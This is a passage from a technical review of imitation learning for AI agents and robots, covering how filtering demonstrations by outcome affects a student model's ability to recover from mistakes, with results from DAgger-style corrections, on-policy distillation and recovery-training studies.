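| The complexity of the policy class, log \|Π\|, does not grow with T, as is typical when the same parameters serve every step | Not directly, though the filtered policy may need a larger class |

Filtering demonstrations by outcome can preserve the second condition. If only the expert's choices are random, Russo's result implies that the successful demonstrations are a fair sample of the filtered policy's own behaviour. Foster and colleagues' theorem then applies with the filtered policy in the expert's place. The condition fails if some successes depend on luck in the environment. It also fails if steps are deleted, because the expert did not produce the shortened histories by acting.

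Filtering always reduces n. Keeping a quarter of the trajectories makes the bound four times as large, so the 0.14 above becomes 0.56.

If each step can earn up to one point, R equals T, so the bound grows in proportion to the length of the task. If the expert chooses at random, as a language model usually does, the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n. It still doesn't depend on T when R is fixed, but if each step can earn up to a point, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T².

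The first condition is the most likely to fail in practice, because developers often train a small student on a much stronger expert's demonstrations. Foster and colleagues show that how mistakes grow then depends on how the student falls short. If the best policy it can represent disagrees with a deterministic expert on 1% of steps on average, a simple form of behaviour cloning that counts disagreements can lose reward in proportion to R × T × 0.01. With one point available at each of 50 steps, R and T are both 50, so this is 25 again. If the student can instead closely match the probabilities of whole trajectories, by a stricter measure, the reward lost when training with log loss still does not depend on T.

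Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly fit the theory. They gave each student the same network architecture as its expert, so that the first condition held, and varied the length of the task. For a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *Beam Rider*, increasing the length from 50 to 500 steps did not increase the student's shortfall. The shortfall did grow with length when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex, and a rough measure of complexity based on the size of the network's weights also grew with length.

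DAgger can still help despite the theorem. Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method can beat their bound on every class of policies, but they also construct a two-step task where asking the expert helps a great deal, because recovering from a mistake is much easier to learn than avoiding it. The expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the second step offers an easy way to correct a wrong first action. DAgger learns the correction from a few episodes, while behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated rule, which takes a number of demonstrations proportional to the rule's complexity.

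The theorem also bounds only how often the student departs from the expert, not what happens afterward, so a student can satisfy the bound and still be unable to recover. This matters little when data is plentiful, because departures are rare, but they are more common after heavy filtering.

### Continuous control

A language model can match an expert's choice exactly because it picks from a finite list of tokens, but a robot that chooses a steering angle or a motor force is always slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error that grows by 10% per step is 117 times larger after 50 steps.

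Small mistakes can grow even in a stable system, where the effect of a small push dies away by itself. Suppose there are two possible robots, each with its own expert, and the demonstrations are not enough to tell them apart. Each expert's corrections keep its own robot steady but would make the other swing more and more widely. Doing nothing would be safe for both robots, but it would not imitate either expert. A smooth, deterministic student that imitates the demonstrations will therefore destabilise one of the robots. In a simulation built on this idea, random commands produced larger errors than the learned policies at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and the random commands did better in the end.

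If the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary demonstrations can prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case. But Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain behaviour cloning works well when the expert's trajectories are spread out enough around the usual path, so the variety of the demonstrations can matter as much as their number.

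Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed two remedies that roboticists already use. One is action chunking, in which the student predicts several actions at once and carries them out before looking at the situation again. A stable system damps errors within each chunk, and the student cannot amplify them by reacting at every step. With long enough chunks, the total error is at most a constant multiple of the student's error on the demonstrations, however long the task. Predicting several actions but using only the first does not give this protection. Chunking failed badly on a simulated running robot whose movements are unstable without constant correction.

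The second remedy is to add random noise to the expert's actions while recording the actions it intended. The noise pushes the robot off course, and the recording shows how the expert brings it back. The data then covers the directions in which the student's errors are likely to push the robot. On the running robot, a single round of such data worked about as well as DAgger, without any attempts by the student. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing noisy and clean demonstrations, because the student learns too little about the normal path from noisy ones alone.

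These results suggest a problem with filtering demonstrations by how smooth or efficient they look. Such a filter would probably remove the noisy demonstrations first, although they contain the corrections the student needs.

Developers may be able to rebuild some of this coverage from clean recordings. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, alter the recorded position of a robot's arm and train the student to rejoin the original movement a few steps later, by any route. This raised the average success rate across 51 simulated manipulation tasks without new demonstrations. The method suits small errors of position, where the way back is usually short. It is harder to see how it could teach a software agent to recover from a wrong diagnosis, because the recording doesn't include the consequences of a wrong edit.

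### Filtering has two separate effects

Filtering leaves fewer examples, which makes the student less accurate at each step. The remaining examples can also cover fewer situations. These two effects can differ greatly in size.

Suppose a student that is on course slips with a fixed probability at each step, and a student that is off course gets back with another fixed probability. Over 50 steps, the average time spent off course is as follows:

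| Training data | Chance of a slip per step | Chance of getting back per step | Steps off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the demonstrations | 1% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Fewer demonstrations of the same kind | 2% | 50% | 1.9 |
| Error-free demonstrations only | 1% | 0% | 10.9 |
| Error-free demonstrations, with half as many slips | 0.5% | 0% | 5.9 |

Doubling the slip rate adds about one step off course, while losing the ability to recover adds about ten. A student that cannot recover spends nearly six times as long off course as the student trained on all the demonstrations, even if it slips half as often. These figures are invented, and a language model may be able to undo an edit before it is trained on any demonstrations. But even with a 5% chance of recovering, a student with the original slip rate spends 5.8 steps off course. The experiments in the next section test how much of the ability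 to recover students lose.

A developer can usually detect the effect of having less data, because the student's loss on held-out demonstrations tends to rise. But if those demonstrations went through the same filter, this test won't detect that recoveries from mistakes are missing from the training data.

### Letting the student start and the expert finish

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* measured covariate shift in software agents. Two students, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, had trained on demonstrations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran the students and the expert 50 times each on ten bugs. They used a text-embedding model to convert the history at every turn into a list of numbers, then measured how far the students' histories were from the expert's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until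 turn 30 and then kept rising. Separate groups of the expert's own trajectories stayed close together, so the natural spread of long attempts does not fully explain the gap. Not all of the gap comes from mistakes, because, as Lauffer notes, a student that takes a different but reasonable approach also ends up in situations the expert never visited.

The researchers tested a remedy that adapts DAgger to language models. The student starts on a bug, and at a random point in the first 30 turns the expert takes over. The expert sees the student's history without being told that another model wrote the earlier turns. In one example, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and then the expert found and fixed it. Unlike DAgger's single corrective actions, these corrections run to the end of the task, so the researchers could test the result and keep only the successes. They also removed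 attempts with repetitive loops and masked the student's turns.

The 32-billion-parameter student had already trained on 2,000 expert trajectories. Further training gave these results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Additional training data | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert trajectories | 40.0% |
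| Corrections, without masking the student's turns | 31.8% |
| Corrections, without removing repetitive loops | 36.4% |

The corrections seem to have helped, since a slightly smaller dataset that included them beat 3,000 pure expert trajectories by 4 points. But 4 points is 20 bugs out of 500, and Slinko and colleagues' repeat runs of a single model could differ by more. The benefit of masking the student's turns is clearer, since training on them as well removed almost all of the gain, even though every one of those trajectories had ended in success.

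Filtering by outcome can also miss loops. An agent that reads the same file over and over may still fix an easy bug and pass the tests. The researchers counted a trajectory as a loop if it repeated the same action three times in a row or ran at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. Only 45 trajectories, under 4% of the corrections, met this definition, but keeping them lowered the score by 3.6 points. The smaller student, tested on a different set of bugs, fell from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% it had scored before the training.

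Training on successes produced entirely by the student worked even worse. It severely reduced the larger student's performance and did little for the smaller one, even after the researchers had removed failures and loops. Data from situations the student gets into is useful here mainly because it shows what the expert does in them.

It is less certain that the corrections worked by teaching recovery. If they did, the students should have learned more from later handovers, when the histories had drifted further. Handovers in turns 0 to 6 gave 31.0%, turns 7 to 15 gave 32.4% and turns 16 to 30 gave 32.6%. Later handovers did give higher results, but the differences are tiny, and training on any of these smaller datasets was not much better than no further training. Classifying the failures with a language model also showed no reduction in loops. Among failed attempts that never submitted a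 fix, 53.7% of the best student's were stuck in a loop, compared with 50.0% for the student trained on expert trajectories alone.

The outcome filter applies to this data too. On the first set of bugs, the expert succeeded in 62.3% of the attempts it took over. The filter removed the rest, which probably included many of the worst situations the student had created.

### On-policy distillation

In 2026 much of the work on covariate shift in language models has turned to on-policy distillation. The student writes a complete attempt, and the expert, usually called the teacher in this work, evaluates every token of it. *OPRD* (2026) describes the standard objective, which in its simplest form is to minimise

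$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_E(y_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

where y is the student's attempt, h_t is everything before token t, and π_E is the expert's policy. Suppose the student has just broken a test and gives a probability of 0.6 to a token that begins another careless edit, while the expert gives it 0.02. The difference in logarithms is 3.4, and training makes that token less likely. The student therefore gets feedback in the situations its own mistakes have led to, and no attempt has to succeed before it can be used.

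The method needs the expert's probability for each of the student's tokens. Lauffer points out that most commercial models do not provide this, whereas expert corrections need only the expert's text.

Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SOD*, compared the approach with ordinary fine-tuning for very small agents that use tools. The expert was a 4-billion-parameter model, and the scores are averages over four benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming:

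| Training method | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.2 | 17.1 |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 9.0 | 25.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.3 | 25.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 20.0 | 36.3 |
| SOD | 24.2 | 43.0 |

The advantage over fine-tuning is large, but covariate shift may not explain all of it, because the demonstration set had about 3,000 trajectories while the set for reinforcement learning had 30,000 tasks.

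On-policy distillation can also put the expert in situations it would never have reached itself. When a small student makes several bad tool calls, the history fills with misleading results, and the expert has to judge the next token from that history. Zhong and colleagues found that the expert's predictions became more uncertain and erratic late in such attempts. Their method, SOD, weights each step by the disagreement between student and expert at the first step divided by their disagreement at the current step, up to a cap. A step with four times the initial disagreement therefore counts a quarter as much. SOD acts like a gentle step filter and has a similar drawback, because it weakens the expert's guidance where the student is furthest off course. The scores suggest that, for these students, the benefit of avoiding bad guidance outweighed this drawback.

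Other researchers try to improve the guidance instead. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) points out that an expert that can solve a problem from the start may still be poor at continuing from someone else's flawed reasoning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, therefore give the expert the student's unfinished attempts and reward it for reaching the right answer from there. On-policy distillation from this expert improved the students' average results in mathematics. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) adds that the standard method judges only the next token, and that this local guidance can be unreliable in some situations the student reaches.

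Students do not always need data from their own attempts. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), carefully tuned training on trajectories from several experts transferred their skills to one student about as well as on-policy distillation. The paper also cites earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning matched an expert that had started from the same base model as the student. The earlier result fits Foster and colleagues' theory, since a student built from the same model as its expert is more likely to be able to represent the expert's policy.

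## Does training only on clean successes remove the ability to recover?

Suppose an expert attempts a task 100 times, makes a mistake in 20 attempts and recovers in 10 of them. The other 80 are clean successes, completed without a mistake. A filter that keeps every success keeps the 10 recoveries, but one that keeps only clean successes removes them all.

| Filter | Trajectories kept | Recoveries among them | Student's success rate |
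|---|---|---|---|
| Keep successful trajectories | 90 | 10 | 80% |
| Keep error-free trajectories | 80 | 0 | 60% |

The last column describes a student that makes a mistake in 40% of its attempts. If it recovers in half of those attempts, as the expert does, it succeeds 80% of the time. If it never recovers, it succeeds 60% of the time and would have to halve its mistake rate to reach 80%.

The 60% figure assumes that the student has only these demonstrations to learn recovery from. A language model has usually seen plenty of debugging and correction before fine-tuning, so training on clean successes might leave its ability to recover untouched. But it might instead weaken that ability, because every action in error-free data works and the right response is always to carry on with the plan, which is usually wrong after an error message.

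### Satellite-data agents trained with and without mistakes

Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, compared the two kinds of data directly. Their agents analyse satellite data by writing Python code that calls specialised tools, and they have up to 25 turns to finish a task. The researchers used 12 tasks for training and 176 others for testing. They built three training sets, each with 100 trajectories per task, or 1,200 in total:

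- **Error-free:** people checked the code by hand, and a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the reasoning to go with it.
- **Mistakes included:** the 32-billion-parameter model attempted the tasks itself, and the researchers kept attempts that ended in the right answer, along with any failed calls and repairs.
- **Mistakes masked:** these were the same trajectories, but training masked the actions that had caused an error or broken the rules for using the tools.

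They trained students of two sizes on each set. The error rate below is the share of a student's actions that triggered an error.

| Training data | 4B accuracy | 4B error rate | 8B accuracy | 8B error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 45.8% | 19.3% | 53.1% |
| Error-free | 33.5% | 57.4% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| Mistakes included | 37.5% | 36.9% | 44.9% | 23.7% |
| Mistakes masked | 41.5% | 31.6% | 46.6% | 18.0% |

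Training on error-free demonstrations made both students more accurate, but a larger share of their actions caused errors. The smaller student's score for choosing the same tools as the reference solution rose from 47.6% to 54.2%, but it was worse at using those tools without triggering errors and at keeping one error from leading to several more.

We can't tell these two problems apart by the error rate. A student that repeats one broken call ten times has the same rate as one that makes ten unrelated mistakes and repairs each of them, if both take the same number of actions. Losing the ability to recover would probably raise the rate, but so would a general decline in code quality.

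The error-free set also differed from the others in ways besides its lack of mistakes. Its code came from checked solutions, and the reasoning was added to fit them, so it included no responses to unexpected results. A hundred checked solutions to one task are likely to resemble each other more than a hundred independent attempts by a model. With only 12 tasks, the students may have memorised a few solutions. A better test of filtering would take the 32-billion-parameter model's successful attempts and remove the ones that contained errors.

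The comparison between the last two rows is cleaner because both use the same trajectories. Masking the mistakes lowered the error rate by more than 5 points for both student sizes. The accuracy gains are less certain, at seven more correct answers for the smaller student and three for the larger one. Both sets contain the recoveries, so this comparison measures the harm from imitating mistakes, not the benefit of seeing recoveries.

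Still, the students trained to reproduce every mistake ended up making fewer errors than they had before training. If copying mistakes were the main danger, their error rates should have risen. The successful repairs, or the more natural reasoning around them, seem to have helped more than the bad examples hurt.

Some of those repairs may have depended on information missing from the students' training data. The 32-billion-parameter model succeeded in only 23.5% of its attempts at the training tasks. To collect more successes, Ouyang and colleagues gave it its failed attempts and a reference solution and had it write a hint for each task. The hints raised its success rate to 69.3%. They were then removed from the training data, so a student might be trained on the expert's fix without the hint that explained what was wrong.

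Reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts made a much larger difference than the choice of demonstrations. For the 4B student trained with masked mistakes, a standard method that rewarded only correct final answers raised accuracy from 41.5% to 58.5% and cut the error rate from 31.6% to 10.3%. The researchers' full version reached 65.9% accuracy and a 6.1% error rate. Among other changes, it does not reward the mistakes in a successful attempt, or penalise the repairs when a successful attempt scores below average for being slow or error-prone. The researchers did not apply reinforcement learning to the student trained on error-free data, so it is unclear whether this would have made up for what that student lacked.

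### Why self-correction data failed in 2024

The recoveries in these demonstrations began with another model's mistakes. Training a student on recoveries from its own mistakes seems better, but an influential early attempt to do this with fine-tuning failed.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues had a model answer a problem and then try again, without telling it whether the first answer was right. They fine-tuned the model on recorded pairs in which a wrong first answer led to a correct second one. The resulting models were hardly any better at correcting themselves.

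One cause was covariate shift. The first answers in the data came from the original model, but fine-tuning changed the student's answers, so its mistakes no longer matched the recorded ones. A student could get better at correcting the recorded answers while getting worse at correcting its own.

The other cause was what the researchers called behaviour collapse, in which students learned to give their best answer on the first try and then change little or nothing. The behaviour-cloning loss partly explains this. A corrected solution often shares most of its text with the wrong one, so a student can predict much of it by copying, and the few tokens that fix the mistake make up a small part of the loss.

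SCoRe replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the model's own pairs of attempts. The initial stage improved the second answer while keeping the first close to the original model's, which stopped the model from learning only to improve its first answer. The next stage trained both answers and gave extra reward when the second improved on the first.

Fine-tuning on recovery data failed in SCoRe, but more recent methods have made it work by continuing from a failed attempt and training the student only on the continuation. The student therefore gets no credit for writing a better beginning. Some methods also collect new failures as the student changes.

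### Continuing from a failed solution

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, applied this idea to mathematical reasoning. They sampled eight solutions to each of 3,000 difficult problems from a 7-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one. They cut each failed solution in half, had the same model continue the first half five times, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. They masked the first half during training.

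Students trained on 6,000 recovery trajectories outscored students trained on 6,000 ordinary successes on all seven benchmarks at both student sizes, by 0.3 to 3.3 percentage points. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the smaller student scored 30.0% before either kind of training, 34.7% after training on successes, and 37.5% after recovery training.

Training on successes therefore didn't make these models worse overall, and they still used phrases that signal self-correction. In their solutions to AIME 2024 problems, students trained on 8,000 successes wrote "I was wrong" 60 times and "reconsider" 29 times, compared with 88 and 66 times after recovery training. These counts don't measure successful repairs, but they suggest that some self-correction survived. One reason is that an outcome filter also keeps solutions with repaired mistakes, so the successes were not necessarily clean.

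The comparison has two weaknesses. The first half of a failed solution may contain no mistake, in which case its continuation is just the second half of an ordinary solution. Recovery data also comes only from problems that the model failed at least once, so these problems are probably harder than those in the set of successes, and some of the benefit may come from their difficulty.

The results with more data show how much the source of the failures matters. The researchers increased the data to 10,000 trajectories and added a second round of recoveries, which started from continuations that had failed in the first round.

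| Training data for the 7B student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 30.0% | 34.4% |
| Successes | 52.2% | 30.0% | 34.9% |
| Recoveries, first round only | 52.9% | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Recoveries, both rounds | 60.0% | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| 4,000 successes and 6,000 recoveries | 62.0% | 43.5% | 37.3% |

The AIME 2025 score of students trained on successes fell from 35.3% with 8,000 trajectories to 30.0% with 10,000. Chen and colleagues attribute this decline to the lack of recoveries, but the score with first-round recovery data also fell, from 40.0% to 33.3%. Only adding second-round failures prevented the decline. Repeatedly sampling the same 3,000 problems seems to stop helping for either kind of data unless the new samples contain different situations.

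The mixture of successes and recoveries did best on four of the five benchmarks in this comparison. That resembles the earlier finding in robotics that noisy demonstrations work best alongside clean ones.

### Repairing a broken environment

A failed mathematical solution is only text, which the model can ignore and start again. A failed software agent may also have deleted files, changed settings or left broken programs running. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) preserved this damage when they trained command-line agents.

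The researchers had a 9-billion-parameter student model attempt each task in a virtual machine and saved a snapshot of the machine whenever the student failed. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then continued from the snapshot. It was given the student's earlier actions and told that the attempt had failed, but not which hidden tests had failed. The researchers kept its continuation if it passed the tests, followed the task's rules, was correctly formatted and didn't contain pointless loops. This produced about 10,000 recoveries, of which they used 6,000 for fine-tuning, with the student's failed actions masked.

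They then used reinforcement learning to train the student on both ordinary tasks and repairing its own recent failures. In each update, eight groups of attempts started from a fresh task and two started from a failure. A queue supplied the newest failures first, so the student practised on the mistakes it was currently making. This addresses the covariate shift that Kumar and colleagues found with a fixed dataset.

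| Training | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Fine-tuning on recoveries | 25.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with recovery tasks | 34.8% |

The 6.8-point gap between the last two rows is the best evidence that practising recovery helped. The model trained with recovery tasks also recovered more often from all five types of error the researchers examined. But it still recovered from at most 32% of errors in planning, implementation, verification and resource management. It did better only with errors in using commands, which often produce an immediate error message.

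The experiment doesn't show what training on clean successes would have done, because Xie and colleagues didn't fine-tune a student on them. Some of the improvement may have little to do with recovery. The final model scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, up from 73.3%, and those are mathematics problems that don't involve repairing anything. Extra practice and learning from a much stronger model could also improve a student's general reasoning.

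### Making "go back" an action

*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that is almost impossible without recovery. The student must find its way through a network of points but sees only the moves available from its current position. A move that looks reasonable can lead to a dead end several steps later. The student can choose its next move, declare that it has finished, or backtrack to an earlier point.

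The researchers first fine-tuned a small model on correct paths. They then let it explore from partial solutions while an exact checker identified its failures. They turned each failed branch into a training example in which the right action was to backtrack to the last useful point. When the model backtracked during a test, the program removed the failed branch from the model's history and inserted a short note about what went wrong.

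| Task | Correct paths only | With exploration and failed branches |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden network | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| Small sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| Small sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld (rearranging stacked blocks) | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The result on the hidden network is dramatic because the correct paths come from someone who knows the whole network, and the student cannot see the information that made each choice correct. The two configuration files posed the same problem. An error-free path can teach the student at most how to make a legal move and perhaps which moves are generally more promising. The student has to try branches and backtrack from the bad ones, which the demonstrations never show.

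Many error-free demonstrations of real tasks may have a milder version of this problem. An expert who already knows where a bug is can go straight to the right file, but a student that doesn't know has to investigate, and some of its guesses will be wrong.

Backtracking explains less of the improvement in Blocksworld, where the student can see the whole problem. The student trained with exploration was the only one to solve nearly 700 tasks, but backtracking helped in just over 11% of those. Exploration also added new successful paths to the training data, which probably account for much of the rest.

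The sudoku experiments suggest that recovery data can be overused. Going through the failed branches three times instead of once improved the students' backtracks but usually lowered the number of puzzles they solved, so a student can learn where to return to without learning what to do next. Repeatedly training and exploring also worked better than fine-tuning a fresh model once on all the collected data. On the mixed puzzles, with the main exploration method, the repeated approach solved 82% and the single round 69%. The single round used failures produced by other versions of the student, so covariate shift may partly explain the gap.

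All these tasks have exact checkers that can identify a failed branch, but in most real work no program can identify exactly where an agent went wrong.

### Recoveries in the data that students didn't learn

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery with 40 simulated robot tasks that contain hidden traps. In one, a key turns only anticlockwise, so a robot that tries the usual direction has to notice that the key is stuck and turn it the other way. The researchers fine-tuned four robot policies on 511 successful trajectories that AI agents had produced by controlling the robot. When each policy had up to three attempts at 31 new versions of the tasks, the best one solved seven.

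The policies recovered poorly even when they started from scenes they had seen in training. In the failures the researchers inspected, a small deviation led to an unsuccessful attempt to recover.

A lack of recoveries in the training data may not be the explanation. Two of the strongest agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had made and repaired a mistake in 87% and 68% of their first-attempt successes, respectively. The demonstrations came from the same collection of runs, so many of them probably contained repairs too. Keeping recoveries in the data does not guarantee that the student will learn them.

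A student can struggle to recover if its inputs don't show what it has already tried. To turn the key the other way after the first direction fails, an agent needs a record of that failure. One of the fine-tuned policies, π0.5, receives only the current camera images and the instruction, so it often can't tell whether it has already tried something. Another, DM0.5-MEM, also receives images from earlier in the same attempt. Removing those images at test time cut the number of tasks it solved in three attempts from six to three.

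The researchers also tried adding failed trajectories to the training data. They labelled each trajectory as a success or a failure in the instruction, and asked for a success at test time. This is a simple form of return-conditioned learning. It made the results worse:

| Policy | Solved after training on successes | Solved after adding labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 30,000 training steps | 5 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
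| π0.5, 50,000 training steps | 7 of 31 | 2 of 31 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 6 of 31 | 1 of 31 |

The numbers are small, but both policies also did worse on the versions used for training. The total amount of training stayed the same, so each failure they were trained on replaced a success, and the experiment cannot separate the harm done by the failures, if any, from the loss of those successes. It still shows that labeling a failure is a poor substitute for demonstrating a recovery. A failed trajectory may contain some useful repairs, but it doesn't show how to get from the final mistake to a finished task, and the label applies to all of its steps, good and bad.

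Recovery also requires working out what went wrong. In a separate test on eight tasks, the researchers gave fresh agents the records of failed attempts and let them retry once. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 43% of these retries when it knew only that the earlier attempt had failed, and in 93% when the researchers also told it the hidden cause. It often couldn't find the problem, though it could usually carry out a repair. Training data that begins after someone has announced a failure, as in ReTerm, gives the student less practice at noticing failures.

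### When better ordinary training is enough

Recoveries also matter less as a student makes fewer mistakes. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 20,000 human demonstrations for the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for simulated household robots. The demonstrations contained almost no recoveries, and a single failed grasp ended many of the robot's attempts.

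To add recoveries, the researchers restored the simulator to moments when the policy had failed and used short scripts to bring the robot back on course. Training on these recoveries raised the success rate for turning on a radio from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. For hanging pictures, the training fixed the failure the script was written for, but the robot still didn't complete the task. Writing and testing scripts for each new task took too long to cover all 100 tasks.

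They also had people take over from the failed states by remote control. For the task of setting up a coffee station, they fine-tuned one copy of the policy on the 200 ordinary demonstrations and another on a mixture in which 5% of the samples came from 70 human recoveries. The average score, which gives partial credit, was 0.267 without the recoveries and 0.367 with them. The difference is large, but with so few test runs it could easily be chance (p = 0.131).

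Larchenko and colleagues dropped both approaches. They report that the recovery data was probably most useful while the policy was undertrained, and that further ordinary training closed most of the gap. They give no figures, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. It is still plausible, because a robot that rarely misses a grasp seldom needs to recover from a missed one. In the opening example, halving the student's mistakes made up for the missing recoveries.

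But ordinary training, which went through the demonstrations about once, did not make the policy reliable. The final policy averaged 0.392 across the 100 tasks and scored zero on eight of them. Recoveries might not have helped much with the hardest tasks. In another experiment, an AI agent could briefly take control when the policy got stuck, but the score stayed at zero in all eight tests on two tasks that required attaching parts precisely. Each time the agent handed control back, the policy still couldn't attach the part.

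## What is lost when failed demonstrations are thrown away?

An outcome filter discards every demonstration that ended in failure, though it keeps those in which the expert made a mistake and repaired it. Experts fail most often on hard tasks, so the remaining demonstrations come mainly from easy ones. A skill used only in hard tasks can then almost vanish from the data, even if the expert used it correctly many times.

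### Successes come mostly from easy tasks

Suppose an expert attempts 1,000 shopping tasks on a website. In 800 of them, a suitable product appears on the first page of search results. In the other 200, the expert has to go to a later page. The expert succeeds in 40% of the first group and 15% of the second.

| Where the product is | Attempts | Successes | Share of all attempts | Share of successes |
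|---|---|---|---|---|
| First page | 800 | 320 | 80% | 91% |
| Later page | 200 | 30 | 20% | 9% |
| Total | 1,000 | 350 | 100% | 100% |

The expert turns the page in all 200 of the harder attempts, but the filter keeps only 30. In the other 170, the expert may have turned the page at the right moment and then chosen the wrong size.

Filtering reweights tasks the same way it reweights actions. It multiplies each task's share of the data by the expert's success rate on that task, divided by the overall success rate. For the later-page tasks, 15% divided by 35% is about 0.43, so their share falls from 20% of the data to 9%.

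The guarantee that the filtered policy is at least as good as the expert assumes unlimited data. With limited data, filtering may remove every example of a hard task. If the expert solves a task in 5% of attempts and the developer collects four, there is an 81% chance that all four fail and the filtered data has no examples of the task. For a task the expert solves half the time, the chance is 6%.

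Collecting more attempts helps only up to a point. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) collected up to 256 attempts by GPT-5 at each of 555 machine-learning research tasks, each of which required improving on a working baseline program. GPT-5 beat the baseline consistently on 175 tasks, occasionally on another 185, and never on the remaining 195, so a filter that keeps only improvements discards every attempt at 35% of the tasks.

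*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. The agents learn from expert demonstrations of fine-tuning other models, and the filter keeps a demonstration only if the fine-tuned model improves. The training tasks included plenty of difficult mathematics, but the experts rarely improved a model on those tasks, so few of the demonstrations were kept. In a shortened version of the benchmark, the resulting agent made no progress on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. An agent trained without the outcome filter made no progress either, so the discarded demonstrations may not have contained much that would have helped.

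### What GPT-4's failed shopping trips contained

In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) examined the discarded attempts. They used WebShop, a simulated store with over a million real product listings, where the agent must buy an item that matches a written request. GPT-4 was the expert and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was the student.

GPT-4 solved only about 35% of the training tasks. The student trained on those successes and then on successes of its own, and it learned to solve about half of the tasks GPT-4 had failed. The rest, roughly a third of the training set, stayed unsolved.

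On many of these tasks the student failed to use two buttons, "next page" and "back to search". If every product on the first page was too expensive, it bought one of them anyway. GPT-4 did press these buttons in its failed attempts, but failed for some other reason. It tried "next page" in 16.8% of tasks, but seldom went on to buy the right product. The filter therefore removed most of the evidence that the button was useful.

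Some tasks need the buttons because a product's details appear only after the agent opens its page. A shopper who wants 250 ml of shampoo may open a promising listing and find only 200 ml and 500 ml bottles. The shopper should then go back and search again, but an expert that does so may still end up with the wrong shampoo.

### Finding the useful part of a failure

Training on whole failed attempts would teach the student the wrong purchases too. Lan and colleagues' method, Exploring Expert Failures (EEF), uses the student itself to find out which of the expert's actions helped:

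1. Train the student on the expert's successes.
2. Let the student attempt every task from the beginning.
3. Restart it from five evenly spaced points along each of the expert's trajectories, and let it finish the task from there.
4. Compare the points from which it succeeds with those from which it fails.

If the student fails when it starts from the beginning but succeeds when it starts after the expert has turned the page, the expert's opening moves probably helped. The method therefore joins those moves to the student's own successful ending and trains on the combined sequence.

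In the reverse pattern, the student succeeds from one point in the expert's attempt but fails from the next, which reveals a mistake by the expert. In one attempt, the weaker expert, GPT-3.5, had to buy a wall lamp but opened a table lamp's page by accident, then went back to search. The student could complete this task from the beginning but not from the table lamp's page. In such cases, the method looks for a successful attempt that passes through the bad situation. It then trains the student only on the actions after that situation and masks the ones that led there.

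The method also keeps at most one solution per task or recovery point, so easy tasks with many solutions cannot crowd out the hard ones. When there are several solutions, it keeps the one with the fewest expert actions.

Lan and colleagues tested EEF on a large and a small set of WebShop demonstrations, and on ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments that takes around 20 steps.

| Training data | WebShop, large set | WebShop, small set | ScienceWorld |
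|---|---|---|---|
| All expert trajectories | 37.2% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| All, with failures labelled as failures | 37.2% | 40.4% | 54.0% |
| Expert successes only | 46.4% | 39.6% | 61.0% |
| RFT, six student attempts per task | 53.6% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
| EEF with GPT-4's trajectories | 58.4% | 46.8% | 68.5% |
| EEF with GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's trajectories | 62.0% | 50.0% | Not tested |

The fairest comparison is between RFT and EEF with GPT-4's trajectories, because both used six student attempts per task. EEF gained 4.8 to 6.0 points. The 62.0% result used eleven attempts per task as well as the extra trajectories, so some of its advantage may come from the additional attempts.

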